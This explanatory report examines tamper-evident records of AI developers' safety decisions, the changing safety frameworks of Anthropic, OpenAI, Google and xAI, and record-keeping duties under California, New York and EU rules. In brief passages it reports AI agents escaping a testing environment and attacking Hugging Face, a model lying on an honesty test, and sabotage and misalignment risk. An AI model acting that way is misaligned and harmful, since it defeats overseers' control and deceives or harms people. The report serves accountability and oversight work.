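# Tamper-evident records of safety decisions and policy changes at AI developers

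## What a tamper-evident record is and what it can prove

A tamper-evident record is built so that changing or deleting an entry leaves a trace that a checker can find. Laboratories kept such records on paper long before they had computers, and cryptographers have worked on digital versions since the early 1990s. These records matter for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models also test them, decide whether to release them, and write the policies for those decisions. Anyone who later asks what a company tested, who approved the release, and which rules applied that day has to rely largely on documents the company holds.

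### How a developer reaches a safety decision

The process starts with a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model shows them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine of the twelve set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the framework requires action. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can give a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

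Evaluations come next. These tests measure how close a model is to a threshold, but they seldom settle the matter alone. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Under the framework, a model first goes through tests that stand in for the real danger, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Staff then weigh other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". The company has also treated models as over a threshold simply because it could not rule out that they were.

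A model over a threshold needs safeguards, such as security against model theft, or filters and monitoring against misuse. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI's rule is to hold the model back until it has added more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group can recommend approving deployment, running further tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 update to that policy. If leadership rejected the group's advice, a record of the decision alone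 would not show that.

The last step is the system card, the public report on a model's tests and safeguards that a developer issues with a release. Evidence of the decision itself is found elsewhere. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes documents like system cards as curated snapshots that staff often compile by hand from internal notes and dashboards.

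A full decision record states what was decided about a model, on what evidence, under which policy version, by whom and when. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold in its framework concerning the automation of AI research. Had the model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. The company added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway. The announcement gives the model, the threshold and the outcome, but unlike a full decision record, it does not name the people who made the determination.

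### Internal decisions and public policy text

Two weeks after that announcement, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had made the determination. Anyone judging the February decision needs the old policy text as well as the evidence, so both need to be recorded.

Records of internal decisions, including test results, advice, approvals and exceptions, sit in company systems that outsiders rarely see. The text of a safety framework is public, but the company can replace it at any time, and readers cannot tell from the current wording alone what it said a year ago. These texts change often. Anthropic's policy page listed eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them with a redline (a copy that marks every insertion and deletion). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) then reached version 3.4 in July, and includes a changelog, the company's own list of what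 changed.

Some of the edits are small. In May 2025 Anthropic changed one footnote in its policy. One of the policy's security standards had explicitly excluded only attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"; the revised standard excluded attacks by insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. A reader worried about theft by staff might disagree, but would need both versions to judge the change. Other edits change the core of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The February 2026 version was a comprehensive rewrite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies' commitments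 appear to have weakened over time, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a weakening from a sensible adaptation without change logs and stated reasons.

A checker also has to be able to compare the two records. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. The new version of the policy, published at the same time, extended the interval to six months. If Anthropic had not disclosed the lapse, a checker would have needed the true test dates from inside the company and the old policy wording from outside it to detect the lapse, because the tests were well within the new interval.

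### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-evident record is one in which any change to an entry shows, even if the record's keeper made it. A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody could alter, a standard almost nothing meets. In digital records, the evidence of a change usually comes from hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit evidence for AI systems, acknowledges that the technique is older than today's AI.

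A tamper-evident record lets people detect changes but doesn't prevent them, so it does no good until someone checks it. A check may show that an entry has changed without showing what it used to contain, so a checker who wants the original needs a copy. A check also can't distinguish fraud from an honest correction unless whoever makes the correction leaves the old text legible and gives a reason.

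### Four claims

People who call a record trustworthy may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

1. The content is unchanged: the text in front of the checker is the text that somebody originally entered.
2. The record existed by a given time, for example before the test results came in.
3. A named person made it.
4. Nothing is missing: everything that should be in the record is there. This property is completeness.

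A date typed on a document doesn't prove when it was written, because anyone can type any date. According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), to show that a document existed before a certain moment, its holder has to cause an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe, such as the publication of its fingerprint. To show that it was created after a certain moment, its author has to include something nobody could have predicted earlier, as a kidnapper does by photographing a hostage with the day's newspaper. The first kind of evidence is far more common, but it only shows the latest date by which the document existed. An author can write a memo in March, have it time-stamped in September and present it as September's thinking. For this reason, Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, advised treating a timestamp in general only as evidence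 that nobody has back-dated the document.

Evidence of who wrote an entry comes from a signature, on paper or in software. A digital signature shows only which key or account signed the entry, so identifying the person takes separate evidence about who could use that key or account.

Completeness is the claim that people most often assume without support. Many digital logs store in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that the entries form a chain. Recomputing the chain doesn't by itself show whether someone has cut off the end, because the remaining entries still link correctly to one another. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a prototype for filtering what an AI assistant can see of a shared screen, reports that the prototype's own chained log passes its check after someone has cut off the end, and even when the log is empty. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor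 who recomputes the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it, but the claim about truncation is too strong unless the auditor also knows from some other source how long the log should be.

A record can satisfy all four claims and still contain false information. For example, it can preserve a false test result for decades and show who entered it and on what day.

### What a laboratory notebook proves

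The bound laboratory notebook is a familiar tamper-evident record and a useful example for distinguishing the four claims. The *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records*, an older guide from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set out the rules with patent disputes in mind. Researchers write in ink in a bound book with numbered pages. They strike through mistakes so that they stay legible, and note the reason in the margin. They never tear out a page or leave a large blank. They sign and date every page, as does a witness, a colleague who understands the work but takes no direct part in it. NIH warned against loose-leaf and spiral notebooks because their pages come out so easily that the US Patent Office gave them no credence.

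Such a notebook gives strong evidence that the content is unchanged, because an erasure marks the paper and a missing sheet leaves a gap in the page numbers. It also gives good evidence of authorship, since the handwriting, signature and witness all point to the same person. The researcher's own date is weak evidence of when an entry was written. The witness's date and the order of the pages are stronger evidence. The entry on page 40 must have been written after page 39 and before page 41, provided nobody left room to add it later, which is why there is a rule against blank space.

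The notebook's page numbers show that no page has been removed, but they cannot show whether the researcher left out experiments, kept a second notebook, or threw away an entire volume. An AI developer's record would have the same gap if staff ran an evaluation five times and logged only one run.

Haber and Stornetta pointed out that paper methods assume that an examiner can find physical signs of tampering and that another party of known integrity has seen the document. Digital files undermine the first assumption because they can be changed without leaving a mark on the disk. The old NIH guide therefore told researchers not to rely on electronic records but to print them and fasten the printouts into the notebook. NIH's *Guidelines and Policies for the Conduct of Research* (2025) now require electronic records throughout, so software has to replace the protection of ink and binding with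 dated entries, a person assigned to each, and corrections that a reader can identify. For patent purposes, the software must also be able to timestamp entries and record signatures. The same guidelines caution that ordinary spreadsheets often cannot authenticate changes.

### Who might want to alter a record

An executive who released a model against advice might, after an accident, want to make the recorded advice look more favourable. A staff member might want to hide a botched test or a missed deadline. An intruder might want to erase the signs of a break-in or embarrass the company. Ordinary internal controls offer some protection against all three. Haber and Stornetta describe businesses that pass records through more than one person's hands so that if one person tampers with them, another will notice. An audit trail can also expose tampering, as long as the person changing a record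 cannot also edit the trail. It is an automatic, time-stamped list of who created, changed or deleted a record and what the record contained before.

Tampering is much harder to detect when the company as a whole does it, because the company runs the servers, sets their clocks, issues the accounts, holds the signing keys and stores the backups. If the people in charge agree on a new version of events, they can have the entire record rewritten and every fingerprint recomputed, and the result will pass every internal check. A laboratory could do the same with a paper notebook by copying every page except the one it wants to hide into a new notebook and asking the same colleagues to sign again.

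Haber and Stornetta found that nothing in a simple time-stamping scheme stops the service from colluding with its customer to certify a false date. That requires two organisations to agree to cheat, whereas a company that both writes and keeps a record can falsify the date alone. The remaining safeguard is to put something outside the company's control soon after the record is made, for instance by anchoring, which means placing the record's hash with an outside party.

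Published policies have the same weakness. Anthropic commits to logging every change to its policy both on its web page and in a changelog inside the document. Comparing the two logs may reveal a careless mistake in one of them. But the second log adds little protection against deliberate falsification, because the company keeps both.

### Who relies on the records, and what people claim for them

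According to Ojewale and colleagues, accountability requires identifiable people, a body that can question them, the possibility of consequences, and records that make actions and reasons traceable. Several parties can question AI developers, but they see very different amounts of information.

A board sees what management brings to it, so it should worry more about omissions than forgeries. Some companies give their overseers other ways to find out what was omitted. Since April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports. An auditor with access to internal systems can compare the record with the systems that produced it. A regulator wants to know whether a company followed its own framework, which some jurisdictions now require it to publish. A court will ask who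 made an entry and whether the text has been changed since. The public can see little beyond the published policies and system cards. Stelling and colleagues say that investors, civil society groups and businesses that build products on the models can use assessments of the frameworks.

Advocates say the main benefit of these records is that reviewers can reconstruct what happened. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, reviewers need to know which version of the model was running, who had approved it and whether anyone had authorised an emergency change. In many organisations, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The system they propose records approvals and waivers (permissions to depart from a standard control) in the same sealed sequence as the technical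 events, each with an owner and a reason. They have built working software for this, but leave it to future research to determine whether such records change how people behave. Good records can also protect people from false accusations. NIH tells its scientists that records can help them refute a false charge of misconduct, and they could similarly help a developer wrongly accused of skipping a test.

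The same paper describes several limits. A trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another, so the bank would still have to interview its staff. Large systems can generate millions of entries, too many to read without tools that summarise them. Record-keeping also shifts some of the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to developers, which raises the question of who controls access to the logs. It can also turn into surveillance of employees. On the legal side, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* treats logging as something that supports oversight duties but does not fulfil them by itself.

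A tamper-evident record is also less useful when the policy it is checked against is vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. If a framework requires a developer to pause only "as appropriate", even a flawless record of the decision not to pause would give a checker very little basis for judging whether the developer followed the framework.

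## What the law requires AI developers to record and publish

Until 2025, AI companies published safety frameworks and system cards mostly voluntarily. California now requires the largest developers to publish such documents, the European Union requires them to show how they manage the same risks, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws explicitly requires a tamper-evident record, but they do require companies to publish some documents and send others to officials. The copies held outside the company are currently the law's main protection against later rewriting.

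Someone who relies on a developer's records can compare the regimes by asking what the developer must record, whether it must keep old versions, when the public sees the records, how long the developer must keep them, and whether alterations must be detectable.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties relevant to records apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

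A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds, how it reviews test results before releasing a model, and how it updates the framework itself. The framework can be separate from the company's best-known policy, as Anthropic's compliance document is. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

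SB 53 does not define "material", so the developer initially decides which edits need explaining. Anthropic described its May 2025 change to the footnote on insider threats as minor. A company that considered a similar edit minor today would publish no justification, and the public would learn of the edit only by comparing the old and new texts.

The 30-day allowance also means that the policy in force inside the company can differ from the one on its website for up to a month. Suppose a developer relaxes a testing rule on March 1, releases a model on March 10 and publishes the new framework on March 30. Anyone using the website to judge the release on March 10 would apply a rule that was no longer in force. A later reader who knew only the publication date might conclude that the release had broken the old rule. That reader would need to know when the change took effect, but the statute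 does not require the company to disclose the date. It also does not require version numbers, a redline or continued access to the old version.

Under SB 53, a developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, must publish a transparency report no later than the release. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this information. Because only a summary is required, a developer can comply without publishing the underlying test logs, and SB 53 doesn't generally require it to keep them. The report also doesn't have to identify who approved the release or which version of the framework they applied, although a full decision record needs both.

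A model used only internally needs no transparency report, because the duty begins when a third party gets access. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use them. But the office holds a dated copy, so a developer that later rewrote its own would risk a mismatch.

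The only explicit retention duty in these provisions concerns redactions. A developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer that redacts one paragraph of its framework must therefore keep that paragraph, but SB 53 does not require it to keep the rest of the document once a new version has replaced it.

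SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they comply with their own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. These violations do not include failing to keep redacted information, so it is unclear what a company would pay for destroying it.

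Because the framework is enforceable, a developer that promised in it to keep tamper-evident decision records could face a cost of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. However, the developer could later drop the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification.

The law's whistleblower protections can also help reveal missing records. They cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and have reasonable cause to report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously. An employee who knows that a test took place may be the only person able to report that it is missing from the transparency report.

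### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature had yet to pass. She signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the original text.

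Much of the new text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats SB 53 almost word for word. Large developers have the same 30 days to publish and justify a material modification. They must also publish the same summaries with each release, obey the same ban on false statements, and keep redacted information for the same five years. As in California, the main penalty clause does not mention failure to keep that information.

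New York's law differs from SB 53 mostly in how much detail it requires and how quickly developers must report incidents. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of its approach. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, so it will reveal little about safety decisions.

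That office could change the rules on records without new legislation. The act lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. If the office required every new version, it would hold a series of dated copies that no developer could edit. The act doesn't oblige the office to do this.

### What earlier drafts would have required

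Lawmakers in both states had earlier written stronger record clauses. The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol", for as long as the model was available plus five years. That copy would have had to include "records and dates of any updates or revisions". The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General, who could have seen the unredacted one on request. It would have had to publish and send an updated copy within 30 days of a material modification.

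SB 1047 would also have required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to readily tell whether the developer had followed them. Stelling and colleagues found that many commitments in the published frameworks do not meet this standard.

The RAISE text that Hochul signed in December 2025, which is preserved in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), had almost the same clause on revisions. It also required developers to record the specific tests and results behind their assessments "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, and to keep that information for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. It banned knowing and materially misleading omissions as well as false statements, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The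 amended act contains no general duty to keep test records and no longer mentions omissions, although leaving something out can still make a statement misleading.

The final laws also omit the independent audits that earlier bills and drafts would have required. SB 1047 would have required one every year from 2026. An earlier print of the RAISE bill from the New York State Legislature required an annual audit and a published report, but legislators removed both before Hochul signed the bill. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the California bill's successive drafts, shows that one version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement too.

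The final laws dropped the duties to keep revision histories and to send frameworks to state officials. These duties would have helped a checker, but they would not have made the records tamper-evident. The developer would have held the unredacted copy and its revision history, and could have rewritten both. The phrase "records and dates" doesn't clearly require the full text of each version, so a company might have argued that a dated list of changes was enough. Sending copies to state officials would have given better protection, because the officials would have accumulated versions outside the developer's control. But those versions would have been redacted, so a change to a hidden passage could still have gone unnoticed unless an official had requested the full text both before and after the change.

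### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places safety duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Meta declined and must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Code is voluntary, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

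The Code's rules on framework changes are stricter than those in either state. Under Measure 1.3, every update, even an immaterial one, must come with a version number, the date of the change and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the European AI Office, which oversees these models, access to the unredacted new text within five business days of approving it internally.

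Measure 1.3 also requires the company to assess its framework periodically, at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The company has to list every time it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment and give the reasons. A lapse like Anthropic's late round of evaluations in 2024 would belong on this list.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the contents of the Model Report that a company writes for releases. Measure 7.2 comes closest to requiring a decision record. The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, a requirement OpenAI has written into its own framework. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators or other external parties influenced the decision. Measure 7.2 doesn't explicitly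 require the names of the people who approved the release or the version of the framework they used, so a company that wants a full decision record would need to add both.

Measure 7.3 also requires the company to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and to explain how it ran and scored the tests. The company must supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office requests them. The Office can compare these samples with the company's summary, though five samples will not expose a carefully falsified test.

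The Office normally gets access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it first provides an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Under Measure 7.6, each updated report must include a changelog, a version number and a date. Under Measure 7.7, the company must share an update within five business days of approving it.

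If the AI Office saves each version it receives, it will hold a series that the company can't alter. But the Code lets a company provide access through a public link, which doesn't preserve the file. If the company replaced the file, the Office could prove the change only if it had downloaded the earlier version or kept its hash.

Commitment 10 covers the records that stay inside the company. Measure 10.1 requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, its safety mitigations, and how it fits into larger systems. The company must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It must also keep the descriptions up to date, but the measure doesn't explicitly require staff to save the old text, so they could overwrite part of the historical record when they update a file.

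The same measure requires the company to keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and mitigation, so that it can show the AI Office that it followed the Code. This duty comes after the ten-year rule, and the text gives it no retention period of its own. The company may keep the information in different places and compile it only when the Office requests it. An account that staff compile two years after a release could be honest and still omit an objection that nobody saved.

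The Code warns in a recital that information about what led to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of the incident. It therefore requires companies to track such information in advance and keep the incident documentation for at least five years, but it does not require anything that would let someone detect overwriting.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. In California, a large developer must publish the framework itself, with redactions allowed. Outsiders therefore rely on the American publication rules to see policy text, while European officials are better placed to check the reasons for a release.

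### The five questions compared

The table includes the two abandoned texts, because they show what a version-keeping duty would have looked like.

| Question | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 1, 2027) | EU Code (for signatories) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE text of December 2025 (replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer record? | Framework, reasons for material changes, summaries of risk assessments, incidents | Same | Framework, Model Report with reasons and results, key decisions, incidents | Protocol and its revisions, audit reports | Protocol and its revisions, tests in replicable detail |
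| Must it keep old versions? | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | No explicit duty, but each update needs a changelog, version number and date | Records and dates of revisions | Records and dates of revisions |
| When is it public? | Material changes within 30 days; transparency report by release | Same | Summaries, only where necessary | Redacted protocol before training; material changes within 30 days | Redacted protocol before deployment; material changes with no stated deadline |
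| How long must the developer keep it? | Redacted information for 5 years | Same | Model documentation for 10 years, incident records for 5 | Availability of the model plus 5 years | Deployment of the model plus 5 years |
| Must alteration be detectable? | No | No | Not under the measures on frameworks, Model Reports, incidents or documentation | Not under the record clause | No |

A developer can therefore meet its record-keeping duties with ordinary files that its staff can edit without leaving a trace. Regulators in medicine and finance, by contrast, have written rules for audit trails in electronic records. The American bans on false statements partly address this gap, since a company that altered a test result and published the altered figure would be making a false statement. But the Attorney General would have to prove the statement was false, and neither state requires the company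 to keep the original log that would show this.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to turn them into binding regulation.

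The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so it is too early to answer the five questions for the accord.

If the audits go ahead, they could restore some of the independent checking that legislators removed from the state bills. Their value as evidence will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and on whether the standards require companies to preserve test results, since auditors can't recover logs that staff have already deleted.

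### Enforcement and federal preemption

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes in its caption, but not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can still rest on a breach of another law.

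The dispute shows why dated internal records matter. In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the testing environment. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Monitoring logs and staff messages could help settle who saw what and when, provided the court can trust that nobody has changed them since July. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

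New York can't enforce the amended RAISE Act until January. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, and large developers can already register with the new state office, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists Illinois SB 315 as starting in 2027. In Europe, Kodama and Chen expected the Commission to begin enforcing the AI Act's duties for these models in August 2026.

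The main legal uncertainty for the American rules is preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that sought to take control of AI regulation from the states. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and New York was still preparing to enforce its act in November 2026.

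Congress could preempt the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Both states also let officials designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as their own for developers to follow instead. Developers who did so would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports. A broad federal statute might remove those duties too, and unless Congress replaced them, American developers could again change their safety policies without publishing a reason.

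## Writing the record of a safety decision

No current law prescribes a complete decision record, so a developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its decisions has to design its own. Someone who wasn't involved, such as an auditor three years later, should be able to work out from the record what the company decided and whether that was reasonable given the evidence it had. The record therefore needs to include the exact model version, the policy version in force, the threshold, the test results with their settings, the safeguards, any open objections, the decision, its conditions, the approver, and the time.

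### The exact model version

The record should identify the model's file of weights (the numbers that training produces), preferably by its hash, together with the settings and tools, so that a reader can tell whether customers got the model that staff tested. A product name isn't enough, because developers often keep training a model after they name it. They can also change how it performs without retraining it, for example by giving it new tools or more time to work on each question.

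The tested and released versions may differ on purpose. OpenAI aims to run its dangerous-capability tests on a version that almost never refuses a request, because refusals would hide what the model can do. A record of such a test needs to identify both versions and explain how staff made one from the other. Public labels can be vaguer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a heading that includes "Mythos 5 and Model 2". A label like "Model 2" is harmless if the internal record links it to a particular file.

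In February 2026, Google and its critics disagreed about which model Google had evaluated. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published any, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

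A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The critics took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, people had used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of the older one.

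The critics' evidence is circumstantial, and Google's side of the exchange comes only from the critics' account. A jump in scores doesn't prove that the weights changed, since the same model can do better with more computing time per question. Google's two answers could also both be true. But neither identifies the file that Google tested, and the second doesn't make clear what the further evaluations covered or whether Google finished them before February 12.

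Google's first answer may not settle the matter even if it is correct, because Google's promise applies to updates that materially improve performance, whether or not the underlying model is new. Google could argue that a puzzle score is weak evidence of dangerous capabilities, but that is not the defence it gave. OpenAI's framework is more explicit about existing models. It calls for a new review when a significant change in how the company deploys one means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

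An auditor could answer the factual question quickly with two hashes, one for the model Google tested and one for the model it served to users on February 12. Google wouldn't have to publish either file.

### The policy version and the threshold

The record should give the policy's version number and quote the threshold that applied. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, so a reader needs the version number to find the text that governed a particular approval. Anthropic's August report also lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report.

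If the company thinks a threshold doesn't apply, it should record that too. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the limit did not cover a model built for programming. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models do. A dated entry would show whether xAI decided on the exemption before or after the release.

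People can also read the same version differently. OpenAI's framework has two levels for each dangerous capability, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity. According to the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI was activating the associated safeguards. Gallagher found an acknowledgement later in the report that these safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

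The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also carry out long tasks without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

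The table in OpenAI's framework gives some support to both sides, but the critics have the stronger case. For a model with High cyber capability, the column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use, with no condition about long tasks. OpenAI's reading has some basis because the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions long-range autonomy.

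A company has to interpret its own policy, but it can record each interpretation before acting on it, including the clause, the reading it chose, the reading it rejected and who made the choice. At Anthropic, interpreting the policy is the job of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. If these decisions aren't in the record, a later reader can't tell a good-faith interpretation from an excuse.

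### Test results and their settings

A score means little unless the reader knows the test conditions. A model that fails a task when it can only write text might succeed when it can run code and try again. OpenAI aims to test models with their most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). If it plans to release a model's weights, it may also retrain the model for the test, as an attacker could. It still treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

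A reader who sees only the figure "38%" can't tell whether the model was weak or the testers didn't try very hard. The entry should give the version of the task set, the tools, the time allowed, the number of attempts and any runs that staff discarded. It should also explain what the test can establish. OpenAI notes that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a model can pass them without having reached it. A reader who saw only "passed" might wrongly conclude that the model had reached the threshold.

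The record should keep the raw results separate from the conclusion, because staff may have reasons to prefer one conclusion. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. A reader who has the raw results can check that belief.

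### Safeguards that were actually running

OpenAI's Safeguards Report is a good template for this part of the record. Under OpenAI's framework, the report should list the ways a release could lead to severe harm and match each one with safeguards. It should also include evidence of how well the safeguards work, an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations. A list of safeguards alone would not show which danger each one was meant to reduce.

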